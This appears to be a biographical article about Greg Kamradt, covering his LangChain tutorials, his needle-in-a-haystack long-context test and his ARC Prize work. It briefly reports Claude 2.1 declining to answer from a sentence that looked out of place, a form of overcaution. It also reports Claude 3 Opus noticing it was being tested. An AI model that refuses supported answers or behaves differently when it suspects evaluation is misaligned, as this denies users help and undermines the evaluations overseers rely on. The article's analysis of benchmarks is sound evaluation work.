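# Greg Kamradt: from Salesforce and AI tutorials to president of ARC Prize

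## Salesforce, Digits and teaching developers to build with AI

Greg Kamradt, a data analyst and teacher of software developers from the San Francisco Bay Area, worked in business analytics and on YouTube before becoming president of the ARC Prize Foundation in January 2025. The nonprofit maintains ARC-AGI, a series of tests that use unfamiliar puzzles and games to evaluate AI systems. People can solve these puzzles and games without special knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all used ARC-AGI, according to *ARC Prize Foundation*, a profile by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The foundation joined Y Combinator's Winter 2026 batch. As president, Kamradt has a say in which tasks go into the test, how models may attempt them and how they are scored, and therefore in what counts as evidence of AI progress.

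A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict how text continues, which lets it answer questions, write code or take actions. It reads text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In an October 2024 essay, *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, Kamradt writes that a good benchmark shows what kind of "good" a system is, as well as how good it is.

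### NetApp, Salesforce and Digits

Kamradt gives the fullest account of his early jobs on a page of his website titled *I'm a B2B technology entrepreneur & educator*. After university he joined the data-storage company NetApp in corporate financial planning and analysis, the department that draws up budgets and forecasts. He got used to very large spreadsheets there, and learned that he liked the analytics and disliked the finance. In 2015 he took a data science course at Zipfian's academy, where he was one of only two business people in a class of 22. He decided that his business background would set him apart.

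That August he joined Salesforce, which makes business software for managing sales and customer service, as a growth analyst on the product data science team. He says he left as Director of Strategy & Growth, leading a team of eight data scientists, visualisation specialists, business analysts and data engineers.

Descriptions of Kamradt's job at Salesforce vary. Ken Jee, who interviewed him for KNN's *What is Langchain and Why Will it Change the World?* (2023), gives the same title as Kamradt. The hosts of The Craft Podcast introduced him in *Decoding Data Science and AI, corporate leadership, and going indie* (2023) as having "led Salesforce's data science team". His speaker biography in MLOps Community's *Building Defensible AI Apps* (2023) describes him as leading growth for the Sales and Service Clouds, two of Salesforce's main products. When the foundation launched, McKay called him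 a "former Salesforce engineering director" in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* (2025).

Most of these descriptions are compatible. Someone who runs strategy and growth may well do so for two particular products. The Craft Podcast's wording is loose, since a group of eight that included some data scientists is much narrower than data science for the whole company. Only McKay's title doesn't fit, because nothing in Kamradt's account suggests he was a director of engineering, although the data engineers on his team might explain the mistake. Kamradt's own account is the most specific and the best one to rely on.

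From Salesforce he went to Digits, a start-up that makes accounting software, as its first business hire. According to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Greg Kamradt*, and Y Combinator, he was in charge of operations and product there. Kamradt describes a less orderly job that included product work, operations, analytics, user research, pricing strategy, administering the customer database and "anything that involved the spreadsheet side of the business". Because Digits had no other business staff when he arrived, leading a function probably meant doing much of the work himself.

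On that page, he does not say when or why he left Digits. He next describes building with AI and helping others learn to do the same.

### The YouTube channel

Before he taught people about AI, Kamradt posted roughly 80 YouTube tutorials on pandas, a library of Python code for handling tables of data. He took pride in his data analysis, but the tutorials "went nowhere", he told the host Demetrios Brinkmann in a June 2025 interview, MLOps Community's *Greg Kamradt* (2025). In October 2022, he saw the launch of LangChain on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

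LangChain is a code library that connects language models to documents and tools. A model on its own only takes in text and returns text, so a developer who wants it to read a PDF, remember an earlier exchange or search the web needs extra code. LangChain supplied much of that code. It included "chains", which run a series of steps in order, and "agents", in which the model picks the next tool to use. Kamradt had been building directly on OpenAI's programming interface, which did not yet offer a chat model, and he saw at once that LangChain made the work a good deal easier.

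Kamradt looked for LangChain on YouTube and found one tutorial, by a developer named James Briggs. So he decided to follow his curiosity and film the result, as he had done with pandas. His channel was then gaining three or four subscribers a day. His first LangChain tutorial brought 16, the second 25 and the third 50. These are his recollections from more than two years later. The timing helped a lot, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and developers who wanted to build something like it had very little to learn from.

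When the speech-recognition company Deepgram picked five YouTubers for learning LangChain, Kamradt's channel, Data Independent, had 24 videos on the subject, second to Sam Witteveen's 33. Many of them walk through a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with code the viewer can run. His beginners' series, LangChain 101, included two "cookbooks", the first covering seven core concepts and the second nine uses. Deepgram's reviewer noticed his steady interest in business applications and reported him as saying that theory did not interest him. In the 2024 essay, however, he called the ARC Prize a change of pace that let him engage with AI's more fundamental ideas.

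The code for the videos is in a public repository that he opened on 13 February 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *Overview and tutorial of the LangChain Library* preserves a copy of its front page, which lists projects people had built and rates the difficulty of each. They include a program that summarises research papers and one in which AI agents order a pizza by phone. Kamradt's own program extracts the names of technologies from job advertisements, and its entry links to one of his posts on X, where he also showed his work. New tutorials were announced in a newsletter. LangChain's *YouTube*, a page of the library's documentation, lists his series as one of four entries under "Tutorials". He later offered a six-week course on the teaching platform Maven, "Build With LLMs", in which students write an app that extracts insights from unstructured text. According to Maven's *Learn directly from Greg Kamradt*,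 he had 1,469 subscribers there in 2026.

Most figures for the size of Kamradt's audience come from biographies of the sort that speakers and founders usually supply themselves. According to one from November 2023, his two-part introduction to LangChain had more than 145,000 views and a tutorial on querying a book had more than 115,000. MLOps Community reprinted both numbers unchanged in June 2025, when they were out of date. In 2026 Y Combinator credited him with 66,000 YouTube subscribers and "100K+ developers" taught. Anyone can check the subscriber count, but the number of developers taught is much harder to verify, because view counts don't show who watched or whether they built anything afterwards. The repository is firmer evidence that working programmers were in the audience. By April 2025, 7,036 GitHub users had starred it, which is a kind of bookmark, and it had 2,004 forks, or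 copies made to work on. The podcast hosts Jee and Brinkmann also both say that they found him through his tutorials.

The Craft Podcast covered going independent in August 2023, but Kamradt's most direct explanation of why the work held his interest is in the 2025 interview. He said that much of life takes more energy than it gives back, but that the tutorials gave back two or three times what he put in, so much that he could not sleep and woke up wondering which one to make that day. This explains why he kept making tutorials better than it explains why he left a salaried job.

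Kamradt also made a business of teaching developers. He worked with companies on product launches, new features and funding rounds, aiming to show developers how to get the most out of each company's tools. He has done much of this through Leverage, which he calls "An AI Product & Education Studio" and has also used to build products, invest and take on clients.

Kamradt's 2023 predictions about AI products survive mostly in summaries. In Jee's summary, he predicted an explosion of them that would change the world, a forecast that, as summarised, was too broad to get wrong easily. In November he and Brinkmann discussed the more specific question of the future of models that developers fine-tune (train further) for niche uses. They also discussed an app he was then building to analyse and summarise start-up pitches. He also got to know Mike Knoop, the Zapier co-founder who later brought him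 into the ARC Prize, through his interviews.

### Questioning a 300-page book

Kamradt's February 2023 tutorial "Question A 300 Page Book" is a good example of his teaching. It shows how to get a language model to answer questions about a text far too long for it to process at once. OpenAI's davinci model could handle about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 English words, including the question, the answer and any source text. The solution, which ML Nuggets' *How to Build LLM Applications With LangChain and Openai* also explains, is to give the model only the passages relevant to the question.

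In *Ask a Book Questions with LangChain and OpenAI*, Cheung rebuilt the tutorial from Kamradt's video and notebook. He used a different book, the 236-page *60 Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, and printed the numbers at each stage.

1. **Load the text.** LangChain extracts the words from the PDF. Cheung's book came to 533,071 characters.
2. **Split it.** The program cuts the text into pieces of at most 1,000 characters, without overlap. Cheung got 701 pieces, about 760 characters each on average, since the splitter tries to break at the end of a paragraph or line. An argument that runs across a break still ends up in two pieces.
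3. **Turn the pieces into vectors.** A second OpenAI model converts each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers that acts as its coordinates in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get nearby coordinates. Pinecone, a database for such vectors, stores them, so the program has to process the book only once.
4. **Retrieve the closest pieces.** The same model turns the question into a vector *q*, and the database looks for the pieces whose vectors *d* lie closest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, *q·d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
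5. **Answer from them.** LangChain pastes the retrieved pieces and the question into a single prompt, and the language model writes the answer.

Step 4 lets a reader search by meaning, without guessing the author's words. Finxter's *Python LangChain Course* makes the same point about product manuals. Cheung asked the model how to explain AI to a five-year-old and got the answer that AI is like a computer with a small brain. The method works best for questions like this one, which need only one or two good passages to answer.

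Cheung also asked who the leaders in the book were, and the model named only eight of the 60. It had received only the few pieces closest to the question, and a complete list would have needed passages from all over the book. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can still produce hallucinations, which are answers that sound convincing but are false. If the search returns the wrong pieces, the model has nothing useful to work from, and nothing in Cheung's code stops it from answering from its training data instead. Pinecone's *Build a RAG chatbot* therefore goes too far when it describes RAG as a framework that "prevents hallucination".

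The code soon went out of date. In February 2024 a GitHub user, jseldess (2024), reported in *Ask a Book Questions* that Kamradt's notebook no longer matched Pinecone's software, which had changed how a program connects to the database. But Pinecone's own guide still teaches the method in 2026, with the same three products. Kamradt's later app ReadSide has the similar aim of letting readers question a text, by highlighting a passage and chatting about it.

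Context windows have since grown much longer. At four characters to a token, Cheung's whole book comes to about 130,000 tokens, and by April 2026 developers were testing models on inputs of a million. A developer could now give a model the entire book without splitting it, at a higher price per question, but the model might still miss the right sentence. freeCodeCamp reports that on MRCR v2, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% at a million tokens and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 74.0%. Kamradt had encountered the same doubt in 2023, when companies were advertising ever longer windows and people on Twitter were complaining that the models used them badly, and he decided to test the models himself.

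## The needle-in-a-haystack test of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in early November 2023 with a context window of 128,000 tokens, four times as long as its earlier models had. Nobody outside the company knew how well the model used the full window, and *Lost in the Middle*, a paper from that July, had given reason for doubt. It found that language models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of their input and much worse when it is in the middle, according to *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Kamradt ran his own test on 8 November.

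### How the test works

Kamradt hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023), the page that introduces his code, calls the sentence the "needle" and the text the "haystack". Other researchers had already hidden passkeys in repetitive filler, but Kamradt used ordinary prose, essays by Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator. According to the needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The question was "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

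For a 100,000-token text with the needle at 25% depth, for example, the program joins the essays end to end and cuts them to length, leaving about 200 tokens for instructions and the answer. It inserts the needle after about 25,000 tokens, or nearly 19,000 words, and about 75,000 more tokens of essays follow. The model then receives the whole text and the question, with an instruction to answer only from that text.

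A second model grades the answer by comparing it with the needle. Kamradt used GPT-4 for this when he tested Claude. His scale appears in Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, which documents the version of the test in a British government testing toolkit. A completely accurate answer scores 10, one with minor omissions 7, a moderately relevant one with inaccuracies 5, one of minor relevance 3, and an unrelated one 1.

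That is one cell of a grid. Kamradt's results slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, from the top of the document to the bottom. One pass through all 225 cells takes about 14.4 million tokens of input. He ran the longer texts twice.

### Results for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1

GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% in all but 27 of the 225 cells. Kamradt reported that its recall weakened in long texts when the needle lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, by Dhinakaran and Jolley (2024) of the evaluation company Arize, reports that recall began to decline above 64,000 tokens and fell sharply from 100,000.

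Seven of the weak cells scored 0%. Seventeen scored 55% or 65%, which probably doesn't reflect partial recall. On Kamradt's scale, a perfect answer and an unrelated one average 5.5, and a perfect answer and one of minor relevance average 6.5, so the model may have found the needle on one attempt and missed it on the other. The fit isn't exact, because a scale that starts at 1 can't produce a zero. Two attempts are weak evidence about any one cell, since even a model that succeeds nine times in ten would produce one hit and one miss in 18% of pairs. But 17 such cells on one grid are hard to attribute to chance.

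Anthropic then gave Kamradt early access to its next model, Claude 2.1, according to his post on X, which DailyAI reproduces. He published the results on 21 November, the day Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) announced a window of 200,000 tokens. The size mattered commercially because Claude had offered the longest window of any major model until GPT-4 Turbo overtook it, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) pointed out in his own *Introducing Claude 2.1*. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* conceded that the company's first implementation of long windows had been unreliable and that models sometimes missed information midway through a text. It presented the new version as an improvement on this point.

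For Claude, Kamradt used a finer grid of 35 lengths and 35 depths, or 1,225 cells. He found that accuracy fell as the texts grew longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported near-perfect recall at the very top and bottom of documents, a decline that began at about 24,000 tokens, and a sharp drop above about 90,000. It called retrieval at the longer lengths useless wherever reliability matters.

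The depths in the Claude run were unevenly spaced. Twenty of the 35 were in the first or last tenth of the document, so the run covered the middle in less detail than the edges. An average over the whole grid would overstate the performance of a model that does well at the edges. The downward trend with length is still well supported, because each length was tested at all 35 depths.

### What the test could not separate

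Both runs used one needle, one question and one author's essays, so they could not show whether a failure came from the length of the text or from something peculiar to the needle. They also could not show whether the model or the software around it was at fault. On the OpenAI forum, a developer posting as Juan reran the weak part of the GPT-4 grid, using seven lengths from 60,000 to 120,000 tokens and seven depths from 20% to 80%. He used the same needle but sent his requests directly to OpenAI's API instead of through a library such as LangChain. GPT-4 Turbo found the needle in all 49 combinations.

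Twenty-eight of those cells had the needle between 20% and 50% of the way down, where Kamradt had seen the model miss it. If the model had missed one time in five there, the chance of 28 hits in a row would have been about one in 500. So something besides luck differed between the two experiments. Juan suspected the way the libraries build their prompts, but he did not rerun the test through a library to check. A change to the model by OpenAI would explain the result just as well. Juan later swapped the needle for a sentence about Amazon's 2022 revenue and again got 100%, on a smaller grid.

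The grader can also be wrong. When Owen Parsons contributed the test to Inspect Evals, he found that Mistral's medium-sized model unexpectedly did worse than its small one. He read the grader's explanations and found that it had marked correct answers about a needle, in which a "Virtual Rocket Band" played on the Moon, as unrelated because no band has ever played there. For most needle positions, between 10% and 20% of the grader's explanations contained the word "unrelated", with a spike when the needle came last. In those cases the model under test often gave the right answer and then added that the sentence seemed out of place. Parsons had used each model to grade itself, so his error rate doesn't carry over to Kamradt's GPT-4 grader, but any method that asks a language model to judge an answer that seems implausible has the same weakness.

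### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded to Kamradt's result in early December 2023. In its own evaluation, Claude 2.1 scored 27%. Anthropic then ended the prompt with the opening words of the model's answer, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score rose to 98%, as Willison (2023) noted in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. A quotation from the document is the natural continuation of that opening.

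Anthropic said it had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer when a document doesn't support an answer, and that this made the model reluctant to rely on a single sentence that looked out of place. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes an example in which Anthropic put a sentence declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text, and Claude 2.1 would not acknowledge the holiday until the prompt changed. Claude 2.1 had far less trouble with sentences that belonged in their documents, according to *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* in the newsletter AI Sidequest, whose writer became more willing to recommend the long context window.

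Anthropic's explanation fits the other evidence, although the company was defending a product it had just launched. The model card appendix, written before the dispute, reports that Claude 2.1 was three to four times less likely to conclude wrongly that a document supported a claim. Kamradt's wording may also have made a cautious model less likely to answer, since the needle was about the *best* thing to do in San Francisco and the question was about the *most fun*. Most important, one extra line could not have raised the score to 98% if the model had been unable to locate the sentence. Much of the apparent forgetting on the heat map was therefore refusal to answer.

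The fix has a drawback that the 98% doesn't reflect, because the reported scores cover only documents that contained the answer. Someone with a real question often doesn't know whether the document answers it, and an opening that introduces the most relevant sentence pushes the model to produce one even when the answer isn't there. Juan did try GPT-4 Turbo on essays with no needle, using a plain question, and it correctly replied that it could not find the information. A fair test of Anthropic's prompt would have included the same control.

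Kamradt's Claude figures fairly record the results a developer got from a plain prompt in November 2023, but they are a poor measure of how much of the text the model could use. The question of how much a score depends on the setup around a model came up again in the 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3.

### Why it spread

Kamradt already had an audience of developers on YouTube and X, and he made the test easy to copy. The code is open, and after installing it a developer can test a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Cohere with a single command. The software marks the answers automatically, and the only real expense is the model fees, which a smaller grid keeps low. By April 2025, the repository had 1,806 stars and 193 forks on GitHub.

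Kamradt's heat map probably helped the test as much as the code did. He made it as a pivot table, a spreadsheet tool for summarising data, and moved it to Google Slides for labels and formatting. Length runs along one axis and depth along the other, so a reader can see at a glance where a model fails. A single average would have hidden the lengths and depths at which GPT-4 Turbo did poorly.

Other developers soon adapted the test. LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task*, which credits Kamradt's post, replaced the essays with Uber's 2021 annual report. At about 290,000 tokens, the report was too long for either company's context window, so this version also tested ways of handling the overflow. *Pressure Testing*, another adaptation, applied the test to open models. Dhinakaran and Jolley present the test as one for RAG systems, which is misleading because Kamradt's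 test gives the model the entire text and leaves out the search step that defines RAG. A good score shows that a model can read what it receives, but it doesn't show whether a search would have fetched the right passage.

### Near-perfect scores

Within months, the best models found the needle almost every time. Anthropic widened the test for its *Claude 3 Model Card*, published in 2024. It chose at random among 30 needles and added a second haystack of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. It ran 20 variations for each combination of length and depth. Every prompt included a version of the extra line from December, so the scores below are not comparable with Kamradt's. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*.

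| Model | Average recall, all lengths | Recall at 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In December, The Decoder had questioned whether the extra line worked only in the scenario Anthropic had tested. Claude 2.1's score of 94.5% partly settles that doubt, because the line worked for 30 needles and two kinds of haystack. The table also shows scores nearing the test's maximum. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.3 points apart on average, too little to help anyone choose between them.

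Claude 3 Opus sometimes noticed that it was taking a test. One needle was a claim that an association of pizza connoisseurs had named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious topping combination. Opus quoted the sentence, said it was unrelated to the surrounding essays on programming and start-ups, and suggested that someone had inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. An Anthropic employee quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* concluded that the industry needed more realistic evaluations.

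The needle is also easy to find because it shares the words "thing to do in San Francisco" with Kamradt's question. A model can locate it by matching those words, with little need to understand the text. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread raised this early on and guessed that less direct questions would give different results. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, later made the same criticism, calling the test a "simple lexical retrieval task" that people use to draw conclusions about long-context ability in general.

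### Harder versions

LangChain extended Kamradt's code into a test that plants several facts, or needles, in a text and asks a question that needs all of them. In one set, three sentences each give one pizza topping (figs, prosciutto or goat cheese), and the model has to name all three. The program puts the first needle at a chosen depth *d* and spaces the *n* needles at intervals of (100 − *d*)/*n* per cent. With three needles and a first depth of 40%, they land at 40%, 60% and 80%. LangChain found that GPT-4's recall fell as the text grew and that the model consistently retrieved the needles near the end while missing those near the beginning. This pattern matches the weak area in Kamradt's first grid and would not have shown up in an average score alone.

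Chroma's 2025 study of "context rot" kept the single needle but made it harder to recognise. It varied how closely the question resembled the needle and added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Because Chroma changed the length but kept the task equally difficult, the study isolates the effect of length better than a real job such as summarising a long report, which gets harder as the report gets longer.

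Kamradt's original design is still used as a basic check. Inspect Evals updated its version in February 2026 and keeps the 15-by-15 grid as the default. EvalScope, an open toolkit for evaluating models, offers a 10-by-10 grid. For more demanding tests, testers now use several facts at once. Openlayer's guide *Needle in a Haystack* (January 2026) reports that accuracy drops from 95% with one needle to 60% with several. Openlayer sells evaluation software and has a commercial interest in such gaps, so the finding that accuracy drops is more trustworthy than the reported size of the drop.

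MRCR v2, the benchmark on which GPT-5.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4, addresses the word-matching problem. It puts several nearly identical requests into one long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the second of several poems on the same subject. Word matching can't distinguish between the poems, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

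## Running the ARC Prize competition and becoming president, 2024 to 2025

In early 2024, a few months after publishing the needle test, Kamradt joined a project centered on whether an AI system can learn something it has never encountered before. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had published a test of this ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in 2019. The test is now called ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of things as a person can.

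### What ARC-AGI measures

Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how skilled it already is. In his 2024 essay, Kamradt illustrates the difference with the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was very good at chess but couldn't play checkers or Go, or make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so by Chollet's definition it had high skill but low intelligence. Kamradt later told MLOps Community that he thinks of efficiency in terms of the energy and training data that learning takes. He estimated that he could teach someone basic Go in about six hours, while the system that beat the best players needed far more practice than any person gets.

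Each ARC-AGI task is a puzzle made of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that Kamradt co-wrote, describes the format. The solver sees a few example pairs, typically three, each with an input grid and its output grid, followed by a test input with no output. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing grid, and gets two attempts. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The puzzles assume only what children usually know by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count small numbers.

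Kamradt put one of these puzzles to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, during a livestream that Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* transcribes. The inputs contain yellow squares with some coloured cells inside. With sizes invented for illustration, the reasoning runs like this:

1. In the first pair, a yellow square four cells wide has one coloured cell inside it. In the output, it has a border one cell thick. "Draw a thin border" would explain this.
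2. In the second pair, the square has two coloured cells and gets a border two cells thick. That rules out the first guess and suggests that the count sets the thickness.
3. The test square has three coloured cells, so its border should be three cells thick. The answer is a block ten cells wide, with the original square in the middle.

Chen saw the rule at once. Knowing it would not have helped him with the next puzzle, because every task has its own rule. Kamradt argued in the essay that any system able to solve the whole set must have learned new skills along the way. The argument depends on the hidden puzzles being unlike anything in the system's training, and by late 2025 the foundation itself had doubts about that.

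### Recruitment and the 2024 competition

Kamradt came across Mike Knoop at a talk on how Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, got its own staff to use AI. He asked Knoop for a recorded interview, and they kept in touch. In early 2024 Knoop told him that ARC-AGI was the most important unsolved problem in AI and that they had to "make it huge", and Kamradt had to ask what it was. Knoop later wrote that he was starting a project and needed someone to help run it, and Kamradt said yes.

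Knoop had given up an executive role at Zapier in 2022 to study AI, partly to find out whether the field was on its way to AGI. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that scores on most benchmarks were climbing towards human level ever faster, while progress on ARC-AGI was slowing. According to ARC Prize's history of the contest, the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the puzzles, and the joint winners in 2023 solved 30%.

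The ARC Prize opened on 11 June 2024 with more than $1 million on offer, including a grand prize of $600,000 for a score of 85%. Entrants ran their code on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, without internet access and with one graphics processor for 12 hours. These limits ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4. Knoop justified the limit on computing power by saying that a system without one could try every possible rule, which isn't how people solve the puzzles.

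Kamradt and Bryan Landers, a designer, led the work, while Knoop and Chollet volunteered as hosts. The essay lists what the job involved:

- **Data:** cleaning and updating the puzzles, and writing a technical guide for entrants.
- **Kaggle:** running the competition itself, which had received more than 10,000 submissions by October.
- **Leaderboard checks:** verifying scores from systems that Kaggle's rules excluded, such as the one submitted by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.
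- **New models:** testing major releases, including OpenAI's o1 in September, and explaining the results.
- **Community:** looking after the Discord server, newsletter, blog and social media accounts, and arranging podcast appearances.
- **University tour:** visiting 14 AI programmes in the United States that autumn.

Kamradt also built dashboards to track how people moved from hearing about the prize to submitting an entry, the way a start-up tracks its customers. Apart from checking scores, much of what he did was closer to his growth work at Salesforce than to AI research.

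More than 1,400 teams submitted about 17,000 entries. The best scored 53%, too low to win the grand prize. The organisers paid out $125,000, of which $75,000 went to three research papers and $50,000 to the five highest-scoring teams. The benchmark remained unbeaten after five months of scrutiny, which ARC Prize (2024) took as strong evidence that no solution existed yet. But the rules excluded the largest models, so the competition could only show that nobody had a cheap, open solution. OpenAI was by then preparing to demonstrate a closed system that solved the benchmark at great expense.

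### The test of OpenAI's o3

In early December 2024, an OpenAI board member emailed the team about a new model with a very good ARC-AGI score. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model was overfitted, meaning that it did well on the public puzzles but would do worse on new ones. To find out, it needed the team's semi-private set, 100 puzzles that the public can't see but that outside companies' models receive during testing. Kamradt had planned to relax and watch talks at NeurIPS, a large AI conference in Vancouver, but he spent the conference testing OpenAI's system.

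OpenAI claimed that its new model, o3, had scored 87%. Its previous model, o1, had reached 32% at most. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with low computing power and 87.5% with high.

The published token counts suggest that OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher on the high setting because it made more attempts at each puzzle, though Kamradt described the setting on the livestream as asking o3 "to think longer". The low setting used six attempts per puzzle and the high setting 1,024, and both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. Chollet speculated that a second model judged which lines of reasoning were worth keeping.

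Kamradt and Knoop showed the results to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on a Tuesday, and he invited them to join that Friday's livestream. They agreed on the condition that they could write their own script. On 20 December Kamradt appeared as president of the ARC Prize Foundation, nearly three weeks before the foundation announced his appointment. He explained two puzzles, gave the scores and called the result a major milestone, because human performance was comparable to the 85% threshold.

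o3 did better than a typical person but worse than a good one. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and a larger group tested later averaged 64% on the public ones. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, mistakenly described o3's result as the first time a model had beaten the top human score.

#### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. According to thezvi's *o3, Oh My*, the critic Gary Marcus said this raised serious questions about the announcement. But Chollet published those puzzles for people to train on, none of them was in the semi-private set, and earlier record holders had used far more practice material.

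OpenAI's account of its intentions is less convincing. A member of the o3 team said nobody had been thinking about ARC during training. On the livestream, however, one host said OpenAI had been "targeting" the benchmark for a long time, and another quickly added that the company had done nothing specific for it. Testing a version of o3 that had never trained on the puzzles would have shown directly how much they helped, but the foundation had no such result to publish.

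Mikel Bober-Irizar, who analysed the results, raised a different objection, that earlier models may have failed on large grids because they had trouble keeping track of so much text. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their rules, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. People don't find the bigger versions harder. Some of o3's gain may therefore have come from reading grids better rather than from working out rules better.

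#### The cost of o3

OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so the foundation estimated the cost from other models' prices. It revised the estimate twice, although the number of tokens o3 used did not change. Gülen (2025) reported the first revision in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think*.

| Date of estimate | Low setting, per puzzle | High setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $20 | about $3,000 |
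| March 2025, at o1-pro's price | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025, at o3-pro's price | about $27 | $4,560 |

Whether o3 qualified for the leaderboard also depended on its price, because the limit was $10,000 per entry. At $200 a puzzle, even the low setting would have exceeded that limit, costing $20,000 for the semi-private set alone. By every estimate, o3 cost more than a person, whom the foundation could pay about $5 per puzzle.

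#### The released model

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the one Kamradt had presented on the December livestream. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% on the low setting and 53% on medium. On high, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for an official score. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, with less computing power and no direct training on ARC puzzles. Because all of this changed at once, the drop doesn't show how much the training had helped the December model.

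### President of the foundation

Knoop and Chollet had paid for the ARC Prize themselves. In the foundation's launch post on 8 January 2025, they announced that the prize would become a nonprofit foundation, with Kamradt as president and a board member.

Sources differ on whether Kamradt is also a founder. ARC Prize's team page lists Chollet and Knoop as co-founders and Kamradt as president, and the launch post credits him and Landers as co-leads of the 2024 competition. Y Combinator lists him as "Founder/President", but its description of the foundation on the same page names only Knoop and Chollet as founders. The foundation's version fits Kamradt's own account, in which Knoop already had the project and Chollet's agreement before offering him a job. Kamradt helped build the organisation from its first competition, and Y Combinator may mean only that by "Founder".

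The foundation's team page describes it as "dedicated to accelerating the development" of AGI. In the launch post, Knoop and Chollet write that, unlike most benchmarks for leading models, theirs is "not trying to measure AI risk with superhuman exam questions". Kamradt told MLOps Community that he wants AGI "pulled forward" because he expects it to be one of the best technologies humanity has ever had. He does not seem to have publicly set out a view on AI risk, but Knoop told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that predictions of disaster from superintelligence were a "mythical story" without empirical support, and that regulators should respond to what systems can actually do.

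### ARC-AGI-2

By the end of 2024 the original benchmark was close to its ceiling. Even without o3, many Kaggle entries combined could solve 81% of the private puzzles. Kamradt compared ARC-AGI-1 to a speedometer that works between 20 and 40 miles an hour. ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation launched on 24 March 2025, was meant to cover 40 to 80.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and the two attempts per puzzle. Its designers removed the evaluation puzzles that programs had solved by brute force in 2020 and wrote new ones to target weaknesses they had seen in reasoning models (ARC Prize, 2025). Some puzzles use shapes as symbols. Others combine several rules or change the rule depending on context.

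The foundation also tested the puzzles on more than 400 people in San Diego. It paid them $115 to $150 for turning up and $5 for each puzzle they solved. At least two people solved each puzzle in the final evaluation sets within two attempts.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person tested | 64.2% | 60% |
| o3 preview, low setting | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) |
| ARChitects, 2024 competition winners | 53.5% | 3% |
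| o1-pro | about 50% | 1% (estimate) |
| o3-mini, high setting | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.3% | 0% |

The foundation also reports a score of 100% for its human panel, but that is because it kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Between two and ten people tried each one, so a puzzle that eight out of ten failed could still qualify. The average of 60% is the fairer comparison for a single AI system. Kamradt said in the interview that the tests showed what a capable person could do, not an average one, and that the foundation had screened people for basic computer skills.

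People still scored far higher than models. Small differences between models' scores meant little, since one puzzle out of 120 is worth 0.8 percentage points, and Kamradt dismissed scores of 3% or 4% as noise.

### The 2025 competition

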